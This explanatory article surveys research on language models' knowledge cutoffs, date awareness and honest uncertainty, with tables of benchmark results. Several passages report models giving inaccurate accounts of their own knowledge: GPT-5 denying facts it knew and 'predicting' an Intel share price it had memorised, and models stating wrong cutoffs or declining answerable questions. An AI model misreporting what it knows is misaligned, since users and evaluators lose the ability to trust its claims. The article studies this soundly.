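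Suppose that companies of a certain kind replace their chief executive every five years on average, and that a user asks who runs one of them two years after the model's cutoff. By the formula for the chance of a change, with $\rho = 0.2$ and $\Delta = 2$, the executive the model learned about is still in post with a probability of $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67. If a correct answer earns one point, giving the name would gain about 0.34 points on average when an error loses one point, but lose about 0.32 when an error loses three. The model should therefore answer in the first case and abstain in the second. It can work this out only if it has some idea of how much time has passed. A model that treats its cutoff date as the present would put the probability close to 1 and answer in both cases.

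Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. As a safeguard, they had each model answer every question twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed.

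The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced the number of correct answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 per cent, so the safer version would have ranked lower on an ordinary leaderboard. When the questions included a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

But stating the rule did not make the models well calibrated. When the penalty for a wrong answer was equivalent to three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored.

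### Objections to the grading argument

The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it describes what an ideal test-taker would do. Whether benchmark scores drive how companies train their models is an empirical question, and we can't settle it with a table of benchmarks. One of the paper's own examples shows that the pressure has limits. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy on those same questions was slightly lower than that of the company's older o4-mini. GPT-5-mini abstained much more, while o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong.

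Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A test that states its penalty for wrong answers is therefore less like real use than one that doesn't, and a model could learn to abstain when a question mentions penalties and guess otherwise. They also concede that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and abstaining leaves out partial answers, which can include stale facts. For example, "Boris Johnson was prime minister in September 2021" is true and useful, but it fits none of the three categories if the grader wants the current prime minister's name.

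A more serious difficulty is that a model may be confident in a stale fact. Penalties discourage low-confidence answers, but Elbadry and colleagues found that models recall many stale facts with high confidence. Checking whether repeated answers disagree wouldn't help much either, because the model can give the same old name each time. In their tests, a method that does this averaged only 0.54 at detecting changed facts.

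The theory's account of pretraining has a similar gap. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model's error rate on facts will be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of all birthdays wrong. This accounts well for made-up facts about obscure people. But the proof assumes that each question has one fixed answer, and it does not predict errors about facts that the text repeats constantly, such as the name of Brazil's president.

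## Does a model know what year it is, and does telling it help?

A model needs some idea of today's date to judge whether a name it learned is still current, but its weights can't contain that date. Chatbots still name a year when asked, and they write about some years in the past tense and others in the future tense. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) investigated where those years come from and whether a developer can change them.

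### Asking for the year, and reading it from the verbs

One of the paper's tests prompts the model for the current year in ten ways, such as asking "As of today, what is the year?" or requesting a story that starts with the current year. The average of the answers is the model's stated year, which the paper calls "declarative".

The other test never asks. The researchers give the model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and look at the probabilities for the next word. "Was" and "were" treat 1960 as past, while "is", "are" and "will" treat it as present or future. They repeat this for every year from 1950 to 2050 and take the earliest year in which the past-tense verbs lose:

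$$\text{implied year} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{was, were}) < p_y(\text{is, are, will})\,\}.$$

If "was" and "were" are more likely than the present and future verbs after "In 2022 there" but less likely after "In 2023 there", the implied year (the paper's term is "associative") is 2023. Present and future have to share a group because English uses the same verbs for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The switch from past to present also appeared with other sentences, including some that put the verb before the year.

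### Where the two years come from

The researchers ran the verb test on 13 base models, which have only been pretrained. The implied year differed from the model's cutoff year by an average of 0.85 years. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to nine months, and more than half of that error came from one model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose implied date was January 2029. An older method, which measures how well a model predicts dated versions of the same text, was off by 2.71 years.

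Eight of the 13 models had an implied year before their cutoff year, four matched it and one had a later year. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the published cutoffs. Llama 3.1, for example, has a listed cutoff of December 2023. The verb test gave April, but *LLMLagBench* (2025), a set of tests for estimating cutoffs, points to October.

OLMo 2 is useful for finding the cause because its developer publishes the training text. Its pretraining has two stages, the first on a large web collection and the second on a smaller, selected one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted which verbs followed "In [year] there" in samples of each. The verbs switched from past to present tense at 2020 in the first collection and at 2024 in the second. The models' own verbs followed the text, and between the stages the implied year moved from 2022 to 2024 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from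 2021 to 2023 for the 1-billion-parameter model.

When prompted for the current year after pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2 gave answers that averaged 2011, with a spread of 15 years between prompts. After the first step of post-training, which used example answers, it replied 2023 to all ten prompts. That was both its cutoff year and the most common year in the examples.

To test the examples' effect, the researchers retrained the model without those that contained a number of 1000 or more, which removed all the years. The model answered 2021 every time, but with less confidence. When they instead added 200 to every year in the examples, the model answered 2223. Training on example answers therefore seems to make a model settle on one year, and the years in the examples largely determine which.

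The two years also appear to depend on different parts of the computation. In the larger OLMo 2, the researchers found a single weighted combination of the hidden-state numbers that marked a year as past or not. When they copied its value from a sentence about one year into a sentence about another, the verb changed to match. Copying the value of a randomly chosen combination did not have this effect. To find what the stated year depended on, they switched off small parts of the network in turn, and the parts that mattered changed with the wording of the question.

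The researchers got yet another result when they asked about 18 things that recur, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. The base versions of OLMo 2 gave the answer that was current at the cutoff for only 4 per cent of the prompts, and a real but older answer for 81 per cent. A model can therefore use verbs as if it were 2023 and still name the Olympic host from years before, which fits the averaging that Dhingra and colleagues described.

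### Changing the year

According to the paper's abstract, giving a model the year in its system prompt changed the stated year 94.6 per cent of the time and the implied year 1.7 per cent. Both figures are in the results, but they describe one small model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, after extra training with a system prompt that gave the year as 2023. Without that training, the figures were 50.7 and 1.4 per cent. (A later table in the paper has slightly different numbers for the same models, 94.0 and 2.0 per cent with the training.)

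The 1.7 per cent success rate overstates the problem for ordinary use. The researchers tried every year from 1900 to 2250 and counted only exact matches, so most of the test involved asking a model to write as if it were in a distant year, such as 1900 or 2200. The implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030. Only twelve of the 351 target years lie in that range, and 1.7 per cent of 351 is about six, so the prompt worked for about half of the targets near the cutoff. A chatbot usually needs to shift its assumed year by one to three years. The shifts were still erratic. A prompt giving the year as 2029 produced an implied year of 2029, but one giving 2041 produced 2024.

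The researchers also tried two ways of changing the weights. In year-shifted fine-tuning, they repeated the training on example answers with every year moved by a fixed amount. In weight editing, they calculated a small change to selected weights, aimed either at the sentence "The current year is" or at the links between years and verbs. These are the results for three of the eight target years, with the stated year first and the implied year second:

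| Method | Target 2008 | Target 2029 | Target 2058 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year in the system prompt, after training with one | 2008, 2020 | 2029, 2029 | 2058, 2030 |
| Year-shifted fine-tuning | 2008, 2020 | 2030, 2029 | 2058, 2050 |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | 2008, 2022 | 2029, 2022 | 2058, 2022 |
| Weight edit aimed at the verbs | 2023, 2005 | 2023, 2029 | 2023, 2060 |

No method reliably moved both the stated year and the implied year. Fine-tuning moved the stated year almost perfectly, but the implied year matched the target in only one of the eight retrained models. Editing the links between years and verbs brought the implied year within six years of all eight targets, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

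Larger models did not solve the problem consistently. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 repeated every year it was given and matched its verbs to the year 53.3 per cent of the time, which is impressive given that some years were as remote as 1900. The 9-billion-parameter version also repeated every year but matched its verbs only 1.1 per cent of the time. Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters did better on the verbs (39.9 per cent) than on stating the year (23.1 per cent). All of these models are smaller than the leading chatbots, so we can't infer from these results how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

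### Repeating the right date and reasoning from an old one

One interpretation is that a chatbot can copy the date from its system prompt when asked, but answers everything else as if the present were near its cutoff. That would fit Bing's error about the year, since Bing gave the correct date and still placed December 2022 in the future. It might also help explain why Gemini 3 denied that it was 2025. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention a similar case from September 2025, in which Google's image model Nano Banana treated December 2024 as the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

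This goes well beyond what they measured. They tested only the single word a model writes after a short phrase, and a model that writes "In 2024 there will" may still work out, when asked, that 2024 came before 2026. They did not test whether models that keep using the wrong tense make more mistakes about films or elections. Bing's error could also have come from something else, such as a tendency to defend its earlier replies.

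If the interpretation is right, a date in the system prompt will help less than developers might expect, because the model also has to apply it. It would then make sense to have the model work out how much time has passed since its cutoff before it answers. With a cutoff at the end of June 2026 and a conversation in early December, the model is missing about five months of news. A chief executive has probably kept the job in that time, but the league table in a football season has certainly changed.

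### Estimating the date without a calendar

A model that nobody has told the date can still make a sensible guess. Its cutoff is a poor one, because the public can't use a model until the developer has released it, and people then go on using it for a year or more. A better estimate is

$$\text{today} \approx A + b + d + \tfrac{L}{2},$$

where $A$ is the month in which the model's knowledge seems to run out, $b$ corrects for thin coverage of the last months, $d$ is the delay between cutoff and release, and $L$ is how long the model stays in use.

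The correction $b$ is needed because a training collection holds little text about its last months, so a model that judges its cutoff by how much it knows will place it too early. Ai2, which develops OLMo, reports that the cutoffs found by testing are in many cases significantly earlier than the claimed ones. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on text up to July 2025 but lists February 2025 as its reliable knowledge cutoff. That five-month gap is a reasonable value for $b$. A model that has been taught its actual cutoff should leave out the correction.

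For $L$, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives retirement dates for eleven older Claude models whose names include a date close to their release. They stayed available for 12 to 25 months, with a median of 14. If people ask questions at an even rate over 14 months, the average question comes seven months after release.

The delay $d$ has changed the most. ChatGPT came out 14 months after its cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1 took about two months, and so did Claude Opus 5, which has a cutoff of May 2026 and a release date of 24 July, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Take a model whose knowledge seems to run out at the end of January 2026:

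| Step | Two-month delay | ChatGPT's 14-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge seems to run out | End of January 2026 | End of January 2026 |
| Add 5 months to get the likely cutoff | End of June 2026 | End of June 2026 |
| Add the delay to get the likely release | Start of September 2026 | Start of September 2027 |
| Add 7 months to get the best guess for today | Start of April 2027 | Start of April 2028 |

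With the two-month delay, people would use the model from September 2026 to the end of October 2027. Ten of those 14 months are in 2027, so "probably 2027" would be right for about 71 per cent of questions. With ChatGPT's delay, the same reasoning gives 2028. A model trained on a lot of text about ChatGPT and little about recent releases could easily overestimate the delay and give a year that is one too late.

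A good estimate can still be wrong on a particular day. The left-hand column has the same cutoff and release date as Claude Fable 5.1. If that model followed this method without being given the date, it would answer "2027" to users who asked for the year in December 2026. Over the model's whole life, though, "2027" would be correct for more users than "2026".

The numbers are rough. Use may peak soon after release and fall when a newer model arrives, which would make the best guess of the current date earlier. The retirement dates apply to models that Anthropic runs, but people can run a downloaded model for as long as they like. Clues in the conversation should override the averages. For example, a log file dated August 2027 rules out any earlier date, unless the log is wrong or invented.

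When a user asks what year it is, the most useful reply gives a best guess and labels it as an estimate, for example "It's probably 2027, but I don't have access to a calendar." Replying only "I can't know" leaves the user without a guess that would often be good enough, and replying only "2027" doesn't tell them that the year is uncertain.

### How the date reaches the model

Most users of chat products never see this guesswork because the software supplies the date. Anthropic publishes the instructions for its Claude apps on a page called *System prompts*, one version of which gives the current date as an example of the information Claude receives at the start of every conversation. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Fable 5.1's published prompt contains one placeholder for the date and time, a few lines from the end.

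Placing the date later in the prompt probably saves computing. A developer can process the unchanging start of a prompt once and reuse the result in many conversations, but only up to the first word that differs. A date at the top would prevent the reuse of everything after it when the date changes.

Other companies' products usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send text to another. The API may or may not give the model the date. Anthropic states that updates to its apps' system prompts do not apply to the Claude API, so a business that builds on Claude should supply the date itself.

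OpenAI appears to have added the current date to GPT-5's prompts. Willison (2025) describes a test of this in *46 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. In August 2025, he sent the model only the words "current date" through OpenAI's API, and it returned the correct day, 15 August. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, and it gave the same date in French. He concluded that OpenAI was inserting a hidden prompt that his own did not replace. This is one person's test of one model, and OpenAI may handle newer models differently.

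In the forum thread *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a developer whose program had to tell past events from future ones asked whether Google adds the current date to each request or developers must include it themselves. Another user thought Google does not add it.

The mistake can spread when a model writes files as well as replies. In October 2025 a programmer asked Cursor, a coding tool built on language models, to add the day's date to some documents. According to the bug report *When asking cursor to add the current date to documents* (2025), Cursor wrote 27 January 2025 instead of 7 October. The wrong date ended up in several files, including a changelog and web pages, and the programmer noticed only when checking them by hand. Cursor did not repeat the error after the programmer gave it the correct date.

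Supplying the date doesn't always work well. One participant in the Gemini thread wrote that the model handled simple cases but still made things up in a project full of references to yesterday, today and now, even with the date in its system instructions.

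## Does the cutoff a model states match what it knows?

A model needs some idea of where its knowledge stops, even if it has today's date. Developers usually publish one cutoff for the whole model, but it learns from many sources, which stop at different times and may contain far more old text than new. Its effective cutoff can therefore differ by subject, and the date it gives when asked may not match the cutoff for any subject.

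### Old copies in new collections

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to measure it. They needed documents that exist in many dated versions, so they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then tested which month's versions a model predicted best.

Their measure was perplexity, which comes from the same penalty that drives pretraining. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity on that text is

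$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. Cheng and colleagues averaged the perplexity of all the pages for each month, leaving out the most extreme values. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Three older models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, gave the result their documentation would suggest. They were trained on the Pile, which includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their perplexity dipped sharply on pages from that month. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's first Llama model, best fitted pages from mid-2019, even though its developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

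To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training collections for text resembling the Wikipedia pages and matched each result to the month whose version it most resembled. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's collection came from versions older than 2023. Most of it had arrived through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A Common Crawl release from 2023 contains pages that other sites copied from Wikipedia years earlier and never updated, some going back to 2016. The developers of another model, FalconRW, had excluded Wikipedia's own site from its training data, but the model still matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020.

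Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses many. Cheng and colleagues found remaining pairs of documents that differed only in spacing or only in citation numbers. Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile includes its 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times to give it more weight. A version of Pythia trained on a deduplicated Pile lost the sharp dip at March 2020 and had an earlier effective cutoff, because deduplication removed the extra recent copies while older copies remained elsewhere in the collection.

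Perplexity measures how familiar a model is with a page's wording, not whether it can answer questions about the page. RedPajama's training text also included the 2023 pages, and the model may have learned new facts from them. Still, the finding supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation that Llama 2 gave outdated answers because its training text contained too little about recent facts. They couldn't check this, but Cheng and colleagues found that the Wikipedia text in a similar collection was mostly old.

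The effective cutoff also depended on the kind of document. Newspapers publish an article once and rarely rewrite it, so there are no old versions alongside the new one. When Cheng and colleagues tested models on New York Times articles, perplexity began to rise for articles from early 2020, about when the models' web data ended.

They could trace these causes only because the developers had published their training text. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone recalls that the team also ran the method on some closed models but could not verify the results. Ai2 has an interest in this point, since it publishes the training text of its own OLMo models. It suggests that developers who find such a gap could flag questions at risk of outdated answers, retrain on newer text or filter out old versions. But filtering could make a model worse at answering questions about the past, such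 as what was true in 2019.

### Finding where the knowledge runs out

Even without old copies, a model would know less about the months just before its cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years. The developer Mazur (2023) showed this with celebrity deaths in *Exploring ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff*. He asked GPT-4 Turbo, whose stated cutoff was April 2023, for the death dates of 168 people who had died since January 2022, asking about each one 50 times.

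The model answered correctly 92 per cent of the time for deaths in January 2022, 77 per cent for January 2023 and 47 per cent for March 2023 (210 of 450 answers, which Mazur gives as 44 per cent). It identified none of the deaths from 1 April onwards. Only nine of the people died in March, so that month's figure is rough, but individual answers also show the decline. When asked about Bud Grant, an American football coach who died on 11 March, the model sometimes gave the right date and sometimes replied that he was alive.

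*LLMLagBench* looks for the same kind of decline using news on all topics. Its developers, at the University of Lodz in Poland, drew some 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. They kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could have predicted, about seven for each week. They instruct the model to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and its scores agreed well with those of two human markers.

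The researchers put the scores in date order and let an algorithm split them into stretches with different averages. In its usual form, such an algorithm chooses the breaks that minimize

$$\sum_{\text{stretches}}\ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{stretch}} (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \;+\; \beta \times (\text{number of breaks}),$$

where $s_i$ is the score on question $i$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average of its stretch. Each break lets the averages follow the scores more closely but costs $\beta$, so a few bad weeks don't count as the end of a model's knowledge. These are some of the results:

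| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Where scores drop | Questions declined after the last drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
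| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

The cutoff dates developers give are usually within a few months of the last drop in a model's knowledge, but several models give cutoffs that are much too early. xAI's Grok 4 had good knowledge of the news for a year after the cutoff it gave.

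OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the oddest case, gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before its scores dropped. A model that treated 2021 as its limit would decline questions about 2024, but gpt-oss-120b declined only a third of the questions about the period after the drop. It averaged 0.19 points out of 2 on the questions about that period, so most of the answers it attempted were wrong.

September 2021 was also ChatGPT's first cutoff, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the same month as one of its two answers. Since 2022, many web pages have included ChatGPT's remarks about that date. A model that hasn't been taught its own cutoff could easily learn ChatGPT's from them, though the *LLMLagBench* results can't confirm that this happened.

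*LLMLagBench* suggests that models with two drops went through separate rounds of training, with less text in the later one. That may be true of some, but at least twelve models from nine companies have their first drop in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that they all ended a round of training in the same month. The questions may get harder at that point, or the companies may rely on web data that thins out then. The last drop is better evidence of a cutoff because it varies from model to model.

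The scoring also has flaws. Some questions have only two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time. The scoring model may also accept outdated facts. The researchers worry that it would give credit for the answer that the boxer George Foreman was alive in 2025, although he died that March. These errors add noise but don't hide a large drop.

### What lies behind "I don't know"

A model may decline a question it could answer. GPT-4o declined nearly every question about events after October 2023. This could be because it had learned nothing about those events, or because post-training had taught it to decline questions about them.

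Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked GPT-4o when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023, it named the correct date, 15 November. This suggests that GPT-4o knew about the meeting, but Paleka and colleagues concede that it might have guessed the day, because news reports in October had already discussed a November visit.

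Researchers often test a model's forecasting by asking it to "predict" events that have already happened. This backtest is worthless if the model learned the outcomes in training, which is why Paleka and colleagues were interested in whether stated cutoffs are accurate. They call a stated cutoff a guideline and not a guarantee, because developers publish it to warn users about unreliable answers, and it may not account for text used in post-training. They recommend allowing a margin of a few months. The only strict limit is the model's release date, and even that fails if the developer later adds news to the system prompt.

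Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this problem on a much larger scale. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. They then set three tasks, which for the inflation rate of June 2023 looked like this:

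- **Value.** The model picks the rate from 3.0, 3.4, 3.2 and 2.8 per cent.
- **Value and claim.** Each rate appears twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with a statement that it is guessing, so one choice out of eight gives both an answer and a claim. The researchers asked this once as a question of memory and once as a prediction.
- **Dated prediction.** The model gets the prediction question again, with an instruction to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and answer as it would on that date.

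Many economic figures barely change from month to month, so a model could score well by repeating an old value. Qian and colleagues therefore measured knowledge on only 1,340 of the facts, leaving out every number that a model could get right this way. For interest rates, where "unchanged" was correct in 78 per cent of months, they gave rises, cuts and unchanged months equal weight. Random guessing would score about 27 per cent.

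These are the results from the value task and the memory question, in per cent:

| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it denies knowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 38 | 95 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54 | 28 | 65 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 20 | 83 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 43 | 48 | 58 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters) | 37 | 69 | 40 | 30 |
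| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 36 | 71 | 38 | 31 |

GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o knew more than they claimed. The two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70 per cent of the facts but did little better than chance.

GPT-5's gap is somewhat smaller than the first two columns suggest. The 76 per cent refers to the 1,340 selected facts and the 38 per cent to all 2,226. On the selected facts alone, the paper's breakdown implies that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45 per cent. Some of its correct answers were also luck. If we assume that it either knew a fact or picked at random, the share $k$ that it knew satisfies

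$$k + 0.27\,(1-k) = 0.76,$$

which gives about 67 per cent. So a fairer comparison is 67 per cent known against 45 per cent claimed, which is still a large gap.

The gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 picked the right price 59 per cent of the time but claimed to know it only 5 per cent of the time. Its claims nearly matched its knowledge on interest rate decisions. A price can be half remembered, so if you vaguely recalled that Intel's shares stood in the mid-fifties in January 2021, you might truthfully say that you didn't know the closing price and still pick 55.51 from a list of four. The test didn't let models express 60 per cent confidence, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the claims might differ if models could state a probability.

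GPT-5 also had a good idea of where its knowledge ended. Qian and colleagues placed that point at the last quarter in which accuracy stayed above

$$C + \tfrac{1}{2}(B - C),$$

where $B$ is the model's accuracy for 2015–20 and $C$ is chance. For GPT-5 this was the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. It claimed to know essentially none of the 231 facts after that quarter. Its trouble was with individual facts from before the boundary. Among those it denied knowing, it got 75 per cent right.

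Llama 3.3 had the opposite problem. Its accuracy on financial facts fell below the threshold after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed to know such facts for dates up to early 2023. Meta's stated cutoff is December 2023. *LLMLagBench* estimates that the model's knowledge of the news ends in September 2023 (October, according to a footnote). The stated cutoff is therefore about three months too late for news and two and a half years too late for monthly financial figures.

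These boundaries depend partly on the threshold chosen. Lowering it moved GPT-5's boundary by at most one quarter. The gap between what a model knows and what it claims stayed at six or seven quarters for Llama 3.3, but grew from one quarter to six for GPT-4o.

The dated prediction task changed what most models claimed to know but not what they knew. When GPT-5 was given a past date, the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge fell from 39 to 1 per cent, while its accuracy went from 76 to 75 per cent. Told that it was 31 December 2020, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January and "predicted" 55.51, the correct figure. The instruction asked it to answer as it would have on that date, so we shouldn't read this as deceit. But it does mean that telling a model to ignore later events doesn't make a backtest fair.

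DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception: a past date made it claim knowledge more often (46 per cent, up from 37). Qian and colleagues also tested several small models trained only on text from before a fixed year. These models scored close to chance even on the earlier facts, so their results could not show whether a strict cutoff would make a model's claims more honest. The study covers none of the leading models of late 2026.

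### When the label is wrong

In the cases so far, the developer's date described the training text reasonably well but was a poor guide to particular facts. Sometimes the date a model gives is itself wrong.

In October 2023 users noticed that ChatGPT had begun to give cutoffs later than September 2021, in some cases September 2023. The journalist Ortiz (2023) got January 2022 from both the free and paid versions, as she reported in *ChatGPT seems to be confused about when its knowledge ends*. She then asked about two events from December 2021, the first death from the Omicron variant of Covid and the winner of the Miss Universe pageant. ChatGPT replied that it had no information because these happened after its January 2022 cutoff, although both happened before it.

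One user suspected that OpenAI had updated the system prompt but not the model. That would explain why people who got "September 2023" could not get recent news from the model. The explanation is less certain for January 2022, the date Ortiz got. A model with a real cutoff of January 2022 would know little about the month before, as GPT-4 Turbo's answers about celebrity deaths show, so two missed questions can't establish where its training text ended.

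In 2026 a model made the opposite error and stated a cutoff that was too early. A developer posting on OpenAI's forum as dmarkin reported, in *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024 and would not reliably state later facts. The date seemed to come from a prompt that OpenAI adds to every request, even when a developer supplies another. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-5.4*, lists a cutoff of 31 August 2025, fourteen months later. Another user got the model to give news from as late as June 2025 without web search, and someone reproduced the fault and offered to raise it with OpenAI's team.

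In January 2023, ChatGPT named Elon Musk as Twitter's chief executive but still gave 2021 as its knowledge cutoff. A stated cutoff that is too late leads users to trust a model on events that are not in its training data. One that is too early can make the model withhold correct answers, which users can't easily notice.

### Anthropic's two dates

Anthropic has tried to solve part of this problem by publishing two cutoffs. The "training data cutoff" is the end date of the broader range of text it used, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025. The January date is more useful to a user deciding whether to trust an answer about the spring of 2025.

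| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 2024 | November 2024 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | March 2025 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | August 2025 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 0 |
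| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | May 2026 | 0 |

The definition doesn't say how accurate a model must be to count as reliable, so Anthropic has room to revise the date. In July 2025, Anthropic described Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as most reliable up to March 2025. By October, it had moved that date back to January and kept March as the cutoff for the training data. The revision was probably an improvement, since *LLMLagBench* found that Sonnet 4's knowledge of the news dropped sharply in December 2024.

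The two dates are also easy to mix up. Anthropic's help page for users lists how far each model's training data goes, and gives August 2025 for both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The table for developers lists August 2025 as the training data cutoff for Opus 4.6 but as the reliable knowledge cutoff for Sonnet 4.6, whose training data runs five months past that date.

For its newer models, Anthropic gives the same month for both cutoffs, January 2026 for Opus 4.7 and May 2026 for Opus 5. The company may have found ways to give recent text more weight, much as the Pile's developers did for Wikipedia by including it three times. But it would be surprising if a model knew the last month of its training text as well as the months before. Anthropic may just be using "reliable" more loosely now.

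The distinction between the two cutoffs has also become harder to find. In November 2026, Anthropic's overview of current models showed a single date, June 2026, for Fable 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models. Anthropic refers readers to its Transparency Hub, a site with summaries of each model, for both cutoffs. The hub's 2 October edition (Anthropic, 2026) gives a cutoff for Opus 5 but none for the 5.5 models.

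## How does announcing a cutoff differ from being honestly uncertain?

A cutoff date describes the whole model, but a user usually wants to know how far to trust one answer. Even an accurate date may not help much with that.

One user asked ChatGPT whether the UK was a member of the European Union. ChatGPT said it was, as of its last knowledge update in September 2021, and added that "circumstances may have changed since then". The UK had left on 31 January 2020, twenty months before that update.

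Mentioning the date made the answer worse, because it turned an outdated claim into one that was never true. The UK had been a member of the EU for 47 years, but it had already left by September 2021. A reader who took the disclaimer seriously would have concluded that the UK was still a member that month and might have left afterwards.

ChatGPT also had the right information. When the user asked about Brexit, it gave the exact date of departure, described the transition period and repeated that there might have been developments since September 2021. It had attached the same caveat to a wrong answer and a right one. The original error probably came from the averaging that Dhingra and colleagues described, since Britain is an EU member in decades of text and the question didn't indicate the year.

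The Washington Times (2023) found a similar mistake when it asked about the wall on the US–Mexico border. ChatGPT gave a decade-old length and left out everything added under Donald Trump, whose first term ended eight months before the cutoff. ChatGPT's answer to Semafor about Elon Musk had the opposite mismatch, mentioning a 2021 cutoff while correctly stating a fact from late 2022.

### What a warning on every answer can tell the reader

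Let $W$ mean that an answer is wrong and $D$ that it carries a disclaimer. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(W \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(D)}.$$

If every answer carries the disclaimer, $P(D \mid W)$ and $P(D)$ are both 1, and the formula reduces to $P(W \mid D) = P(W)$. The disclaimer then gives the reader no information about any particular answer.

Suppose a chatbot gets 20 answers in 100 wrong. If it puts a warning on every answer, the reader knows at best that each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If it instead puts warnings on 30 answers, and 15 of those are wrong, an answer with a warning has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong and an answer without one has about a 7 per cent chance, so the reader knows which answers to check first.

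In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), players of a trivia game decided whether to rely on an artificial assistant or look the answer up. Half the assistant's answers were wrong, and players who always relied on it scored a total of zero, as did players who always looked answers up. The same warning on every answer could push a player from one of those strategies to the other, but to score above zero, players needed some way to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

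The computer scientist Andrew Ng asked for this kind of variation within days of ChatGPT's release. He wrote in The Batch's *ChatGPT Mania, Crypto Fiasco Defunds AI Safety, Alexa Makes Up Stories* that real experts speak confidently about what they know and explain the limits of their knowledge, and that models should learn to do the same.

### The chance that a fact still holds

An answer about the present can be wrong because the model had the fact wrong at its cutoff, or because the fact has changed since. If $a$ is the chance that the model had it right at the cutoff, $r$ the average number of changes per year and $t$ the number of years since, the chance that the answer is right today is roughly

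$$a \times e^{-rt}.$$

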